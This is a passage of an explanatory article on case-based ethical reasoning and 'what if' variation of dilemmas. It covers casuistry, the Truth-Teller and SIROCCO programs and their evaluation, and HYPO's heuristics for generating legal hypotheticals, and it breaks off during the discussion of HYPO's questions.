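# Hypothetical variation in case-based ethical reasoning: can AI systems consider alternative interpretations of a dilemma?

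## What is case-based ethical reasoning, and what can be varied in a case?

Case-based ethical reasoning is deciding what someone ought to do by comparing their situation with others, especially ones where the right answer is already clear. A *case* is a described situation, real or invented, in which someone must choose what to do. A *dilemma* is a case with serious reasons for each of two or more incompatible actions, and a *reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an action. People who reason this way also vary the facts of a case, asking, for example, what would change if the client already knew or if someone else stood to lose. Computer programs could compare dilemmas before they could vary them in this way. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, report that several of the ethicists who graded their early program, Truth-Teller,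 objected to its lack of any "what if" analysis.

The older name for reasoning from cases is casuistry. A casuist starts from a *paradigm case*, one whose right answer is clear enough to use for comparison, and asks how far a new case differs from it. In *Principles and Particularity* (1994), the bioethicist John Arras gives an example from medical research. Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments on prisoners are a paradigm of wrongful research, and the lesson seems to be that nobody may experiment on people without their free and informed consent. Now suppose the medical director of a nursing home wants to study why elderly patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. These patients cannot consent, so the casuist has to ask whether the same lesson rules out this study.

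The casuist answers by comparing the who, what, where and when of the study with those of the paradigm case. The subjects are patients, whereas those in the paradigm were enslaved prisoners, and the researchers will film meals rather than freeze people. The work happens in a regulated home with a review board, after families have agreed and under the eye of an ethics committee. The study may differ so much from the paradigm that it is acceptable even without the patients' own consent. The casuist uses these details to decide how much weight the consent principle carries, rather than fixing that weight beforehand.

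Often two comparisons support different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) gives the example of surrogate motherhood contracts, which resemble agreements with babysitters in one respect and agreements with prostitutes in another. Someone has to decide which resemblance matters more, and the cases alone are not enough to decide it. Arras makes this point against the more radical casuists, who hope to do without principles altogether. He argues that they already need some idea of what is morally relevant in order to place a case in one line of cases and not another.

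Medieval Catholic casuists used a checklist to describe an action: where, when, why, how, by what means, to whom and by whom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Casuistry flourished in the sixteenth century, when overseas trade and exploration raised questions that the old rules didn't fit well, such as whether a Christian could insure a ship. A century later it had a reputation for excusing whatever people wanted to do, and Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) harshly mocked it. According to the encyclopedia article *Casuistry* (2018), the word began as an insult.

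Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Toulmin had worked on the staff of an American national commission on research with human subjects, and Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes his account of it. The eleven commissioners usually agreed on detailed recommendations, but when asked for the principles behind their agreement, they appealed to their own traditions, such as Catholicism or humanism. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that moral understanding lies first in recognising clear examples of cruelty or kindness, lying or truth-telling, and only afterwards in theory. One commission is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does explain the appeal of casuistry, since people who will never agree on a moral theory may still need to reach a decision together.

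### Strong's five steps

The bioethicist Carson Strong turned this style of reasoning into a procedure for medical dilemmas. As McLaren and Ashley report it, the reasoner should:

1. Identify the middle-level principles and the duties of particular roles that bear on the situation. (A middle-level principle, such as one about confidentiality, is more definite than a moral theory and more general than a verdict on a case.)
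2. Identify the courses of action open to the person.
3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. Strong's word for these is factors, and comparison with similar cases helps to find them.
4. Find, for each course of action, a paradigm case in which that action would be justifiable, and name the principle that would justify it. The paradigm can be real or invented.
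5. Compare the case at hand with the paradigms, and determine which of them it is closest to, going by the morally relevant factors present.

The procedure requires imagination well before the final comparison, because someone has to think of the available actions and may have to invent the paradigms. The comparison itself still takes judgement, because the procedure has no formula for how close a case is to a paradigm, and two factors on one side do not automatically outweigh one on the other.

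### Victor's case

Victor is a young lawyer who runs his own business. A client needs a complex legal transaction of a kind Victor has never handled. Should he tell the client about his inexperience?

McLaren and Ashley wrote this dilemma in a form their program could use. It has two actors, an attorney named Victor and his client, and two possible actions for Victor, telling the truth or staying silent. Six reasons bear on the choice.

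| Reason | Action it favours | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The client's right to the information a consumer needs for an informed decision | Telling | Client |
| The client's right to know that a professional is inexperienced | Telling | Client |
| Avoiding some unknown future harm | Telling | Client |
| Earning goodwill that may pay off later | Telling | Victor |
| Financial gain | Silence | Victor |
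| Professional status and opportunities | Silence | Victor |

Strong's procedure shows why the case is not quite trivial, even though every reason for silence serves only Victor's interests. A paradigm case for telling might be a surgeon about to perform a risky operation for the first time on a patient who assumes the surgeon has long practice. A paradigm case for silence might be an accountant who has never filled in this year's edition of a familiar tax form. Victor's case falls somewhere between them. The complexity of the transaction makes it more like the surgeon's, but how much more depends on details missing from the three-sentence description.

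### Three kinds of "what if"

"What if" can refer to three different operations on a case, each of which produces a different kind of result. The idea of an *interpretation* helps distinguish them. An interpretation is a complete set of assumptions about the actors, actions, reasons and facts that fits everything in the case description. A short description usually fits many interpretations.

One way to vary a case is to change a stated fact. If Victor has handled thirty such transactions, this contradicts the description, so it is a different case rather than an interpretation of the original. It is also no longer a dilemma, because Victor has no inexperience to disclose. If he has handled only one, he probably still faces a dilemma, but a different one from the original.

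A reader can vary a case by **filling a gap in the description in different ways**. The description of Victor's case omits the consequences of a mistake. Victor might be able to correct any error in an afternoon, or the client might have pledged a house as security and would lose it. Both assumptions fit the description, so they belong to alternative interpretations of the same dilemma, but the reason about future harm is far weightier in the second. Victor may know which is true, but a reader who cannot ask him has to make an assumption.

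Details left out of a case can change how we judge it. Arras tells one hospital case twice. In the short version, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his room and wandering the corridors, where he may infect others, and the question is whether the staff may lock him in. In the long version, the staff had promised the man a television and a telephone, and he went looking for them when neither arrived. His room was very cold, and the hospital was short of blankets. Nurses took away his clothes to keep him from wandering, and a guard handcuffed his hands and feet to the bed. The doctor in charge, who was pregnant and afraid of infection, had never spoken to him. He refused one drug as a painful injection but accepted it through a vein, though he later began pulling out the drips. The question is the same in both versions, and the danger to other patients remains.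 But in the long version, his "noncompliance" looks partly like a response to the way the hospital treated him, and the staff have other things to try before locking him in.

A gap can also concern what an action means. Arras describes a burn patient who refused treatment and asked to die. Robert Burt, who wrote about the case, suggested that the refusal might have been less a decision than a way of asking those around him whether they still cared for him. The patient's words and injuries are the same on both readings, but respect for his autonomy may call for a different response to each.

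A case can also be varied by adding an action or an actor that the description omits. For example, Victor might ask an experienced lawyer from another firm to check his work, or the client might have a business partner whose money is also at risk. If an addition fits the description, the result is an interpretation of the same dilemma; otherwise, it is a different dilemma. The outside lawyer fits, but a senior partner who supervises Victor does not, because Victor runs his own business. The outside lawyer would not fit either if the description limited Victor to telling the client or handling the matter alone and in silence.

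A new action may soften a dilemma without removing it. If a colleague checks the documents, the risk of harm to the client falls, but the client still has a right to know about Victor's inexperience. An addition can also resolve a disagreement. Arras recalls a dispute in an intensive care unit over a family's request to scale back aggressive treatment. Some of the staff favoured a gradual withdrawal, while others objected that the unit existed to provide aggressive treatment. A colleague, Nancy Dubler, suggested that the real issue was how to provide hospice care inside an intensive care unit, and both sides accepted this as a way to resolve the dispute.

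It is not always clear whether a detail is a stated fact or a gap. For example, nothing in the description rules out that the client already knows, but it would then be odd to ask whether Victor should tell them. Most readers will assume the client doesn't know, and will treat "what if the client knew?" as a change to the case. A reader who goes strictly by the wording could call the client's knowledge a gap.

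Practised reasoners seem to use all three operations. In *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, Ashley and Keefer (1996) gave twelve dilemmas about disclosing information to fourteen high-school students and six graduate students of medical ethics. In one dilemma, a doctor believes an elderly patient needs more hospital rest than Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, will pay for. The doctor must decide whether to report a more serious condition than the patient has. One graduate student said no, because it would cheat everyone who pays for the system. Another looked for options the dilemma didn't mention, including a free-care fund at the hospital and a different but correct diagnosis that Medicare would cover for longer, and accepted the false report only if all of these failed.

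The graduate students mostly reasoned from the duties of a role, such as a doctor's duty to provide adequate care. Ashley and Keefer graded such answers by complexity. To reach the top level, an answer had to describe conditions under which a different action would have been right, or reject one action and specify an alternative. Nearly 40% of the graduate students' answers reached that level, compared with about 3% of the high-school students'. The results were preliminary, and nobody had yet checked whether two people would code the answers alike. Ashley and Keefer had also picked dilemmas that invited comparison and expected the graduate students to compare them, but the students rarely did, which counts against casuistry itself. In this small sample, asking "what if" seems to be a more natural part of skilled ethical reasoning than explicitly comparing cases.

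### Factors, dimensions, hypotheticals and counterfactuals

Some of the vocabulary comes from research on legal argument, where a *precedent* is a past case whose decision guides new cases. A *factor*, in a narrower sense than Strong's, is a feature that is either present or absent in a case and favours one side when present. For example, the client's dependence on Victor's professional skill is a factor that favours telling. A *dimension* is a range along which a case can lie, from most favourable to one side to most favourable to the other. The size of the client's possible loss is a dimension, ranging from a trivial fee, which favours silence, to the client's house, which favours telling. Victor's experience is another dimension, and he is at the very end of it in the case description.

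A *hypothetical* is an invented case, made by changing something in a given case to test a judgement or an argument. For example, suppose Victor had already handled thirty transactions. If he may stay silent in that case, that supports the idea that his inexperience creates the duty to speak in the original. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something in the case had been different, such as "had Victor told the client, the client would have hired another lawyer". A counterfactual is true or false, whereas a hypothetical is a case in which one judges what Victor should do. The two are often used together, because judging a hypothetical usually requires a view about what would follow from each action in it.

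### What a system would have to do

To handle Victor's case this way, an AI system would have to perform five tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

A reasoner has to find the assumptions, which is difficult because the description doesn't state them. The medieval checklist can still help. For example, the reasoner can ask *to whom* Victor would be disclosing his inexperience (a first-time buyer or a company with its own lawyers) and *when* the question arises (before the client has hired him or halfway through the work).

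The system then has to choose which assumptions to vary. Ten open yes-or-no questions already give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and most gaps in a case, such as the colour of Victor's office walls, do not matter. To choose well, the system has to identify which gaps bear on the reasons, so it needs some grasp of moral relevance before it judges any variant.

Next it has to build a coherent variant. If it replaces "never" with thirty past transactions, it must also remove the client's right to hear about Victor's inexperience and Victor's fear that admitting it will cost him the fee, because either would contradict the new facts.

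It also has to decide what Victor should do in the variant, and why, without assuming that the verdict on the original case still applies.

Finally, the system has to compare the results. A changed verdict affects what to tell Victor, although it does not by itself show how much a factor matters in other cases, since factors may interact. If Victor ought to speak up on every plausible interpretation, the missing details do not change the advice, and the system can give it without conditions. If the answer depends on how much a mistake would harm the client, a flat yes or no is a guess, and the system would do better to give a conditional answer or ask Victor what the client stands to lose.

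## How did the first programs compare dilemmas, and what did ethicists find missing?

Truth-Teller, a program built by McLaren and Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh, performed something like the last of those five tasks, comparison, and only on cases that a person had already analysed. It took two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and wrote a few paragraphs on their similarities and differences, without giving a verdict on either. A typical text gave reasons why the first person had the stronger case for telling the truth, then reasons why the second did, but did not decide between them.

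McLaren and Ashley were interested in what they called weak analytic domains, fields such as law and ethics where people have to justify their decisions by argument because no formal proof will produce the answer. People in these fields find it hard to combine abstract principles with specific cases. Reasons are less abstract than principles but more general than cases. Truth-Teller was meant to compare cases to decide whether a principle or a reason applies more strongly in one than in another. Strong's fifth step calls for that kind of comparison, but Truth-Teller did not attempt the other four steps.

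### What the program works from

The input to Truth-Teller is a network of labelled entries for each case, because the program cannot read a story. The entries cover the actors, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action.

Every case has a truth teller, who must decide whether to speak, and a truth receiver, who would hear the truth. Anyone else the disclosure would affect is an "affected other". The program connects these people using about 80 types of relationship, including family ties, commercial dealings and acquaintance. It groups these types under more abstract headings, such as high trust, minimal trust and authority.

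One possible action is always to tell the truth, and another is to avoid telling it, whether by silence or an outright lie or something in between. A case can also include a third option. For example, Rick knows that his father is having an affair and that his mother does not know. He could talk to his father before deciding whether to tell her.

The reasons belong to a hierarchy based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. The top level has four general reasons for telling the truth or withholding it: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Every more specific reason falls under one of these. Each reason is also labeled with how critical the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle backs it.

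McLaren and Ashley illustrate the program by comparing Victor with Terry, who coaches a Little League team. Halfway through the season, Terry discovers that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. He must decide whether to ignore this. Terry is the truth teller and the league's authority is the truth receiver. The affected others are Sammie, Sammie's teammates and the players on other teams. Terry has two reasons to tell the league and two to stay silent.

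| Reason | Action it favours | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Setting children an example of honesty | Telling | Sammie, the teammates and players on other teams |
| Fairness under the rules of the game | Telling | Players on other teams |
| Competitive advantage | Silence | Terry, Sammie and the teammates |
| Avoiding emotional distress | Silence | Sammie |

### Matching the reasons and labelling them

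The program works in four phases: alignment, qualification, marshaling and interpretation.

During alignment, the program matches telling the truth in one case with telling the truth in the other. None of Victor's specific reasons is identical to any of Terry's, but some match at a higher level of the hierarchy. The client's two rights to information and the other teams' claim to a fair game all count as fairness. Victor's fee and professional standing match the team's competitive advantage because all three are benefits. Terry's reason to set an example of honesty has no counterpart, so the program marks it as unique to his case.

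In the qualification phase, the program attaches labels that raise or lower the importance of a reason. It starts by labelling each reason within its own case. Here are the labels for the client's right to know that Victor is inexperienced and for the rule about age.

| Label | Client's right to know of inexperience | Fairness under the rules of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Expected trust | High | Average |
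| Expected duty | High | Average |
| Backed by a principle | Yes | Yes |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |
| Criticality | Average | Average |

The first two labels follow from the relationships. A professional adviser has a closer duty to a client than a coach has to children on other teams. Victor's reason rests on the principle that professionals whom others depend on should disclose their inexperience. Both reasons count as altruistic because telling the truth benefits someone other than the teller.

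The criticality label, by contrast, is "average" for Victor's reason because the story contains no comment about critical consequences. The program therefore treats missing information about the stakes as if it were a description of ordinary stakes.

Next, the program compares the reasons that it has matched. The rule, which McLaren and Ashley give in a footnote, has two conditions. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if and only if at least one of them holds:

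- X has higher criticality than Y.
- X is stronger than Y on at least one of four qualifiers (trust, duty, altruism and principle) and weaker on none of them.

The two fairness reasons tie on criticality, so the first condition fails. The second holds because Victor's reason is stronger on trust and duty and equal on the other two. The program concludes that fairness supports telling the truth more strongly in Victor's case than in Terry's.

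This rule often produces no ranking. If one reason involves more trust, another is more altruistic, and both are equally critical, neither is stronger. That seems right for a program that cannot weigh trust against altruism. The rule also compares only two reasons at a time, so it cannot determine which action has better support overall.

Taken literally, the rule can also make each of two reasons stronger than the other. Suppose one reason is to save a stranger's life and another is to respect a client's right to information. The first has higher criticality, the second involves more trust, and they are otherwise equal. The first reason is stronger by the first condition, but the second is stronger by the second condition, because criticality is not one of the four qualifiers. Presumably the second condition should apply only when criticality is equal. Readers may never have seen this contradiction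 in the program's output, because the program has a separate way of handling dilemmas whose stakes differ sharply.

### Choosing what to emphasise

The marshaling phase selects material for an argument. The program first assigns the pair of cases to one of five comparison contexts.

| Comparison context | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Comparable dilemmas, similar reasons | The cases share reasons, identical or abstractly similar, both for telling the truth and for not telling it |
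| Comparable dilemmas, similar criticality | The cases are alike because the possible consequences are critical |
| Comparable reasons | The cases share one or more similar reasons for telling or for not telling, but not for both |
| Incomparable dilemmas, different reasons | The cases have no similar reasons for the same kind of action |
| Incomparable dilemmas, different criticality | The possible consequences differ in how critical they are |

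Victor's and Terry's cases fall into the first context because in both, fairness is a reason to tell the truth and benefit is a reason not to. Here the program starts with the similarities, then collects the differences that support telling the truth. The same reason can appear in both steps, as fairness does, first because the cases share it and later because it is stronger in Victor's.

The fourth phase, called interpretation, turns the selected material into English, using a different pattern of sentences for each context. The name does not refer to alternative interpretations of a case.

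The resulting text gives one argument that Victor has the better-supported case for telling the truth, based on the greater trust and duty in his relationship with his client. It gives four arguments for Terry. Terry can set an example of honesty for children, and the competitive advantage he would protect by keeping quiet is "probably small". His reasons for telling the truth are also all principled and all altruistic, whereas one of Victor's is neither.

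The count of four arguments to one is less decisive than it may look, because the last two of the four both depend on a single entry, the goodwill that Victor might earn by being open with his client. This is a reason *for* telling the truth, yet it counts against Victor twice, once because no principle backs it and once because it is selfish. The program confuses how much credit Victor deserves for honesty with how strong the case for honesty is. A self-interested motive may reduce the credit, but it is hard to see why it should weaken the case.

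The text also omits two of the reasons in the input. Victor might spare his client an unknown future harm by speaking, and Terry might spare Sammie distress by staying silent. The first is a reason for Victor to tell and the second is a reason for Terry not to, so both would have helped the argument for Victor. Without them, the text gives a somewhat one-sided comparison.

The program's comparison of Victor with Josh is quite different. Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer on the run. The man has killed two of his three former wives, and he asks where the third, Josh's neighbour Judy, lives. The program assigns this pair to the last context. It begins with the consequences, which are a matter of life and death only in Josh's case, and describes the two dilemmas as difficult to compare. It then gives Josh's reasons for withholding the truth: the danger to Judy's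 life and the distress her murder would cause her family. Finally, it lists all six of Victor's reasons as far less critical, without arguing about who has the better case for honesty.

This is what McLaren and Ashley mean by sensitivity to context. The program uses Victor's reasons differently depending on which case it compares with his. The entries for Victor's case are the same in both runs, but this comparison includes the reason about future harm, which the comparison with Terry left out.

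### How the ethicists graded it

Five ethicists graded Truth-Teller's work. They included Carson Strong, whose procedure had helped to inspire the program, and Matt Keefer, Ashley's co-author on the study of high-school and graduate students. McLaren and Ashley called this a formative evaluation, meaning its main purpose was to find out how to improve a program still in development.

In the first experiment, the ethicists read 22 comparisons. Truth-Teller had written 20 of them, about pairs of cases chosen at random, and a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written the other two. The ethicists knew that some texts came from people and some from a program, but not which ones or how many. They were told to treat each text like a short answer from a college undergraduate and to ignore clumsy wording unless it badly affected the substance. They graded each text from 1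 to 10 on reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context.

In the second experiment, they read five more comparisons of Victor's case with other cases, including Terry's and Josh's, and graded the five as a set.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller (mean) | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people (mean) | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| The better of the human texts | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
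| The other human text | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller about Victor (graded as a set) | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

McLaren and Ashley report all of these grades except those for the weaker human text, which can be calculated from the human mean and the better text's grades. The weaker text's grades show how much the human average depends on a single good answer. On completeness, the two human texts were 2.2 points apart, while their average was only 1.5 points above Truth-Teller's. Two of Truth-Teller's 20 texts received higher grades than the weaker human text on all three measures.

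Two texts are too few to establish how well people do this task. Even if the graders had seen no difference in quality between the human texts and the program's, a human text would have ranked first about one time in eleven, because two of the 22 were human. The people and the program also wrote about different pairs of cases, so the people may have had easier ones. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge both limitations and explain that a stricter design would have been premature. They conclude that the program makes mostly reasonable comparisons, though not as good as those of humans. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second. The program's twenty texts averaged slightly above 6, which suggests competent but limited work, at least by the standard of an undergraduate's short answer. The human texts show only that some of the program's output fell within the range of what educated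 people wrote.

The grades in the second experiment are higher on all three counts, and the largest rise, 0.9, is in context sensitivity. McLaren and Ashley explain this partly by noting that it is easier to see a program adapt its comparison when one case stays the same and the other changes. But the second experiment included no human texts, and one grade for a set of five may not mean the same as an average over separate texts.

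### The complaint about fixed assumptions

The graders raised the objection about "what if" analysis in their written comments. In McLaren and Ashley's summary, the program "makes immutable assumptions". None of the three grades measured this directly, so it is impossible to tell how many points the program lost for it.

The comparison with Terry contains several assumptions of this kind. The program assumes that the stakes for Victor's client are average because the story does not mention them. It assumes high trust between the lawyer and client because that is usual in such relationships. It calls Terry's competitive advantage "probably small", although Sammie is the star player and half the season remains. The word "probably" marks this as a guess, but the program never repeats the comparison with a large advantage.

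The list of actions is also fixed. Truth-Teller can represent a third option, as it does for Rick, but only if that option is in the input. It cannot add options itself, such as Victor asking another lawyer to check his work or Terry speaking to Sammie's parents before going to the league.

The ethicists' complaint seems reasonable, because whether fairness is stronger in Victor's case than in Terry's can depend on facts that neither story contains. A good undergraduate would probably mention this. Someone could still object that the ethicists marked the program down for not doing something outside its job, which was to compare two given cases.

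McLaren and Ashley accepted the point and replied that "what if" analysis would need a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and actors. They were considering having the program modify cases to take account of factors, as in HYPO, Ashley's earlier program for legal argument.

The entries for Victor's case show why they thought the representation was the obstacle. The entries don't record how many such transactions Victor has handled or how much money his client has at stake. His inexperience appears only indirectly, through the client's right to know about it. For the variant with thirty past transactions, the program therefore has no number to change and no connection that would lead it to remove that right. A person could rewrite the entries and run the program again, but then the person would be doing the hypothetical analysis.

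The graders also commonly objected to matches made high up in the hierarchy. One questioned the link between enhancing professional status and making a financial gain, which the program groups together as producing benefit. McLaren and Ashley considered two explanations. The hierarchy might need a more specific category in between, such as selfish benefits from a job, or people might look mainly for exact matches when they think about ethical dilemmas. The second explanation is more serious for Truth-Teller, because the program can compare Victor's and Terry's dilemmas only through abstract matches, on fairness and benefit.

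### SIROCCO and the facts of decided cases

The later program SIROCCO addressed another difficulty. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) explains that ethical principles are too abstract for a machine to apply easily by formal deduction. For example, an engineer may accept that public safety comes first and still not know whether that requires reporting a hairline crack in a wall to the city.

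An intensional definition of a term or principle gives the conditions that something must meet. For example, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. An extensional definition points to examples instead. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that principles in law, politics and ethics are difficult or even impossible to define intensionally in a form that allows deduction. But when experts explain their decisions, they often link a principle to particular facts of the case. Over many decisions, these links form an extensional definition of the principle.

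Engineering has many such explanations. In 1954, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) created a Board of Ethical Review to give expert opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The board's seven members are all licensed engineers, and it has issued more than 650 opinions. SIROCCO, short for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes, used opinions from this board. To "operationalize" a principle is to tie it to facts in this way.

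Suppose an engineer finds dangerous wiring in a block of flats, and the owner asks her to keep quiet. A board decides that she must report it, and explains that the principle of public safety applies because the tenants are in danger and the owner refuses to act. Someone enters the case in the program and links the principle to those two facts. Later, another engineer discovers that a client is concealing a weakness in a footbridge. An ordinary text search might miss the connection because the two stories have few words in common. But in both, people are in danger and a client refuses to act, so a program with these links can suggest both the principle and the earlier case.

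For a program to compare cases, people must describe them consistently. McLaren and Ashley (1999), in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, describe a limited language for representing a wide range of ethics cases and a web tool that helps people use it uniformly. They also tested how sensitive the first stage of retrieval was to small variations in a case's description. The test is useful because two people may describe the same events slightly differently, and the results should not depend much on who wrote the description.

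The main test of the idea was an ablation experiment, in which a researcher removes one part of a system and measures what is lost. McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that did not use the links between principles and facts, and found that the links help predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new problem. SIROCCO also did better than a program that searched the full text of the cases without the links. McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, had also found that the links made predictions more accurate than those of competing approaches.

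The ablation is better evidence than the grades Truth-Teller received, because the two versions differ only in the feature being tested. But it supports a narrower claim, since a system can find the right principles and precedents for a dilemma without settling what the engineer ought to do, especially if two of the principles conflict.

Work on the board's opinions continues, and language models can now do some of the encoding. The doctoral dissertation *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026) describes ProEthica, a system that uses large language models, constrained by a formal vocabulary, to extract nine kinds of component from a case. The method covers roles, obligations, actions and the order of events. Truth-Teller's entries covered the first three at least in part but had no way to record the order of events.

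SIROCCO did not remove the limitation that the ethicists had found in Truth-Teller. It was designed to retrieve decided cases and parts of the code that would help engineers and students analyse a new case, but it did not invent altered versions of that case. The sensitivity test used variations to check the retrieval, not to give users alternatives to think about.

Retrieval can still help a person ask "what if". If the board has decided a similar case in which the client already knew of the danger, the engineer can see what the board concluded under that assumption. The older case then serves partly as a hypothetical, with the advantage that experts have already judged it. But the engineer can only use cases that came before the board, and these usually differ from the new one in several ways at once. If the client in the older case knew of the danger and had also promised to fix it, the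 engineer cannot tell from the board's decision what difference the client's knowledge alone would have made.

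## How can a program generate a hypothetical from a given case?

If an engineer cannot find the right comparison among a board's decisions, a program could build one. HYPO, Ashley's earlier legal program, did this in the 1980s for disputes over trade secrets in software. He developed it with Edwina Rissland, his doctoral supervisor at the University of Massachusetts. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, recall that its first task was to create hypotheticals, hence its name.

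The model for HYPO was the United States Supreme Court, whose justices interrupt lawyers with invented cases. In *Lynch v. Donnelly* (1984), the question was whether a city could display a nativity scene at Christmas. The justices asked the lawyer who opposed the display about a scene small enough to be a Christmas tree ornament, and about an exhibit of "just three camels out in the desert and a star". They also asked about the Ten Commandments on the frieze of their own courtroom. Rissland and Ashley pointed out in *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (1986) that questions like these move a case along ranges, such as the size of the display or the strength of its religious content. A program given these ranges could generate hypotheticals by moving a case along them.

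### The seven parts of a dimension

In a trade secrets case, a company (the plaintiff) claims that a competitor (the defendant) has taken its confidential information. The defendant can argue that the plaintiff had been giving the secret away. HYPO represents this argument as a dimension called "secrets voluntarily disclosed". Like every dimension in the program, it has seven parts.

| Part | Content for "secrets voluntarily disclosed" |
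|---|---|
| Claims (the legal complaints it bears on) | Misappropriation of trade secrets |
| Prerequisites | The companies compete over a product; the plaintiff has confidential information about it; the defendant has gained access to that information; the plaintiff has disclosed some of it to outsiders |
| Focal slot (the fact that places a case on the range) | The number of outsiders told |
| Range | Whole numbers from 0 upwards |
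| Direction that strengthens the plaintiff | Fewer people told |
| Significance | Courts have treated these facts as a reason for deciding such claims |
| Cases indexed | *Midland-Ross* and *Data General* |

In the last row, Midland-Ross told 100 people and lost, while Data General told 6,000 and won. These results don't fit any cutoff below which plaintiffs win and above which they lose. Telling more people therefore weakens a plaintiff's case only if other things are equal. They were not equal here, because all 6,000 people Data General told were under agreements not to pass the information on. HYPO has a separate dimension for this, "disclosures subject to restriction".

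Even with the second dimension, it isn't certain why Data General won. Ashley's doctoral dissertation, *Modelling Legal Argument* (1988), describes two ways a lawyer could read the decision. The agreements may have preserved the secrecy that the law requires, or the court may have relaxed the requirement, in which case the decision could also help a plaintiff who disclosed secrets to people who had promised nothing. A single dimension shows which side a change helps, but not how large the change must be to alter the outcome or how much the dimension counts against others.

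### Two steps and five heuristics

Rissland and Ashley demonstrate the program on an invented dispute, *Widget-King v. Cupcake*, between two companies that make competing products. Cupcake has gained access to confidential information about Widget-King's product and saved money in developing its own.

HYPO first checks the facts of this starting case, called the seed, against the prerequisites of each dimension. "Competitive advantage gained" applies because Cupcake saved money. Rissland and Ashley call a dimension a *near miss* when the only unmet prerequisite is the one tied to its focal slot. "Secrets voluntarily disclosed" is a near miss because the description mentions no disclosure to outsiders. "Vertical knowledge" is another. It concerns whether the secret is technical, which helps the plaintiff, or is about customers' business operations, which helps the defendant.

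The second step is to modify the seed. Most possible changes are pointless, so HYPO uses five heuristics to pick changes that might matter in an argument.

H1 changes the facts of a case so that a near-miss dimension applies. In Widget-King, for example, HYPO adds disclosures to, say, five people and links them to the confidential information. The number can come from a real case or be more or less arbitrary.

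H2 makes the case weaker or stronger along a dimension that already applies. HYPO first looks for a precedent to set the size of the change, and picks an amount more or less arbitrarily if it finds none. To weaken Widget-King's case, it can raise the number of people from five to 150, above the 100 at which Midland-Ross lost, though Widget-King could still reply that Data General won with 6,000. To strengthen the case, it can use *Telex v. IBM*, where IBM won after spending twice as much on development as Telex, and raise Widget-King's spending to at least twice Cupcake's.

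With H3, the program uses a related dimension. Two dimensions conflict if a real case, such as *Data General*, is strong for the plaintiff on one and weak on the other. HYPO can therefore put all 150 people Widget-King told under nondisclosure agreements, which might outweigh how many there are.

H4 pushes a case to an extreme. Widget-King might have told its secret to nobody, to 6,000 people (the most in any stored case), or to ten million (the most the program allows). Rissland and Ashley admit that the program does not represent the obvious fact that a secret known to ten million people is no longer a secret, even if they all promised to keep it, so the lawyer has to notice this.

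H5 moves the seed towards a decided case to create a "near win". If Widget-King's secret is about its customers' business operations, its position looks weak, because the plaintiff in *Automated Systems* lost over information of that kind. To strengthen it, HYPO takes *Telex* as its target and adds the facts that helped IBM there. In the resulting hypothetical, the information halves the time needed to develop the competing product, and Cupcake has paid a former Widget-King employee a large sum to use it. Widget-King's lawyer can then cite *Telex* and argue that even knowledge about customers deserves protection here.

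An earlier version of HYPO had produced a similar case by accident. It changed the plaintiff's secret from novel technical knowledge about computer hardware to knowledge about bank accounting practices. Under the precedent *Automated Systems*, this change should have badly weakened the plaintiff's position. The attorney using the program, rather than HYPO itself, saw at once that the precedent was different, because the knowledge in the new case was unique and employees could not have learned it elsewhere. Rissland and Ashley then gave HYPO heuristics for building such cases on purpose.

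One change can also make others possible. Once the people who heard Widget-King's disclosures have signed agreements, another dimension, whether they received anything of value for signing, becomes a near miss. If they didn't, the agreements may be unenforceable, and the disclosures may hurt Widget-King after all.

HYPO can reanalyze a case after changing its facts and compare the arguments before and after. Ashley did this with a real case, *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*, in which the plaintiff had disclosed its secret to seven outsiders. On the original facts, only the defendant had a precedent that the other side couldn't counter with a closer one. When HYPO changed the facts so that all seven disclosures were restricted, both sides had one. Ashley therefore advises the plaintiff's attorney to find out whether the disclosures really were restricted. HYPO doesn't determine who should win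 either version, so it suits a lawyer preparing for court better than someone who has to decide what to do.

### Which facts to ask about

The program also uses near misses to identify what it needs to find out. *Knowing What to Ask Next and Why* (Ashley, 1986) starts from a shorter version of Widget-King's case, which omits the fact that Cupcake saved expense. No dimension applies to this version, and the three near misses are competitive advantage, disclosure and vertical knowledge. HYPO chooses among them according to its current goal.

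If the goal is to build Widget-King's case, HYPO's first question to the user is whether Cupcake saved time or money. The only precedent stored under that dimension is *Telex*, which the plaintiff won, so the answer can only help Widget-King. The question about disclosure comes second because that dimension has precedents on both sides. If the user replies that Widget-King told 110 people, Cupcake can cite *Midland-Ross* and Widget-King can cite *Data General*.

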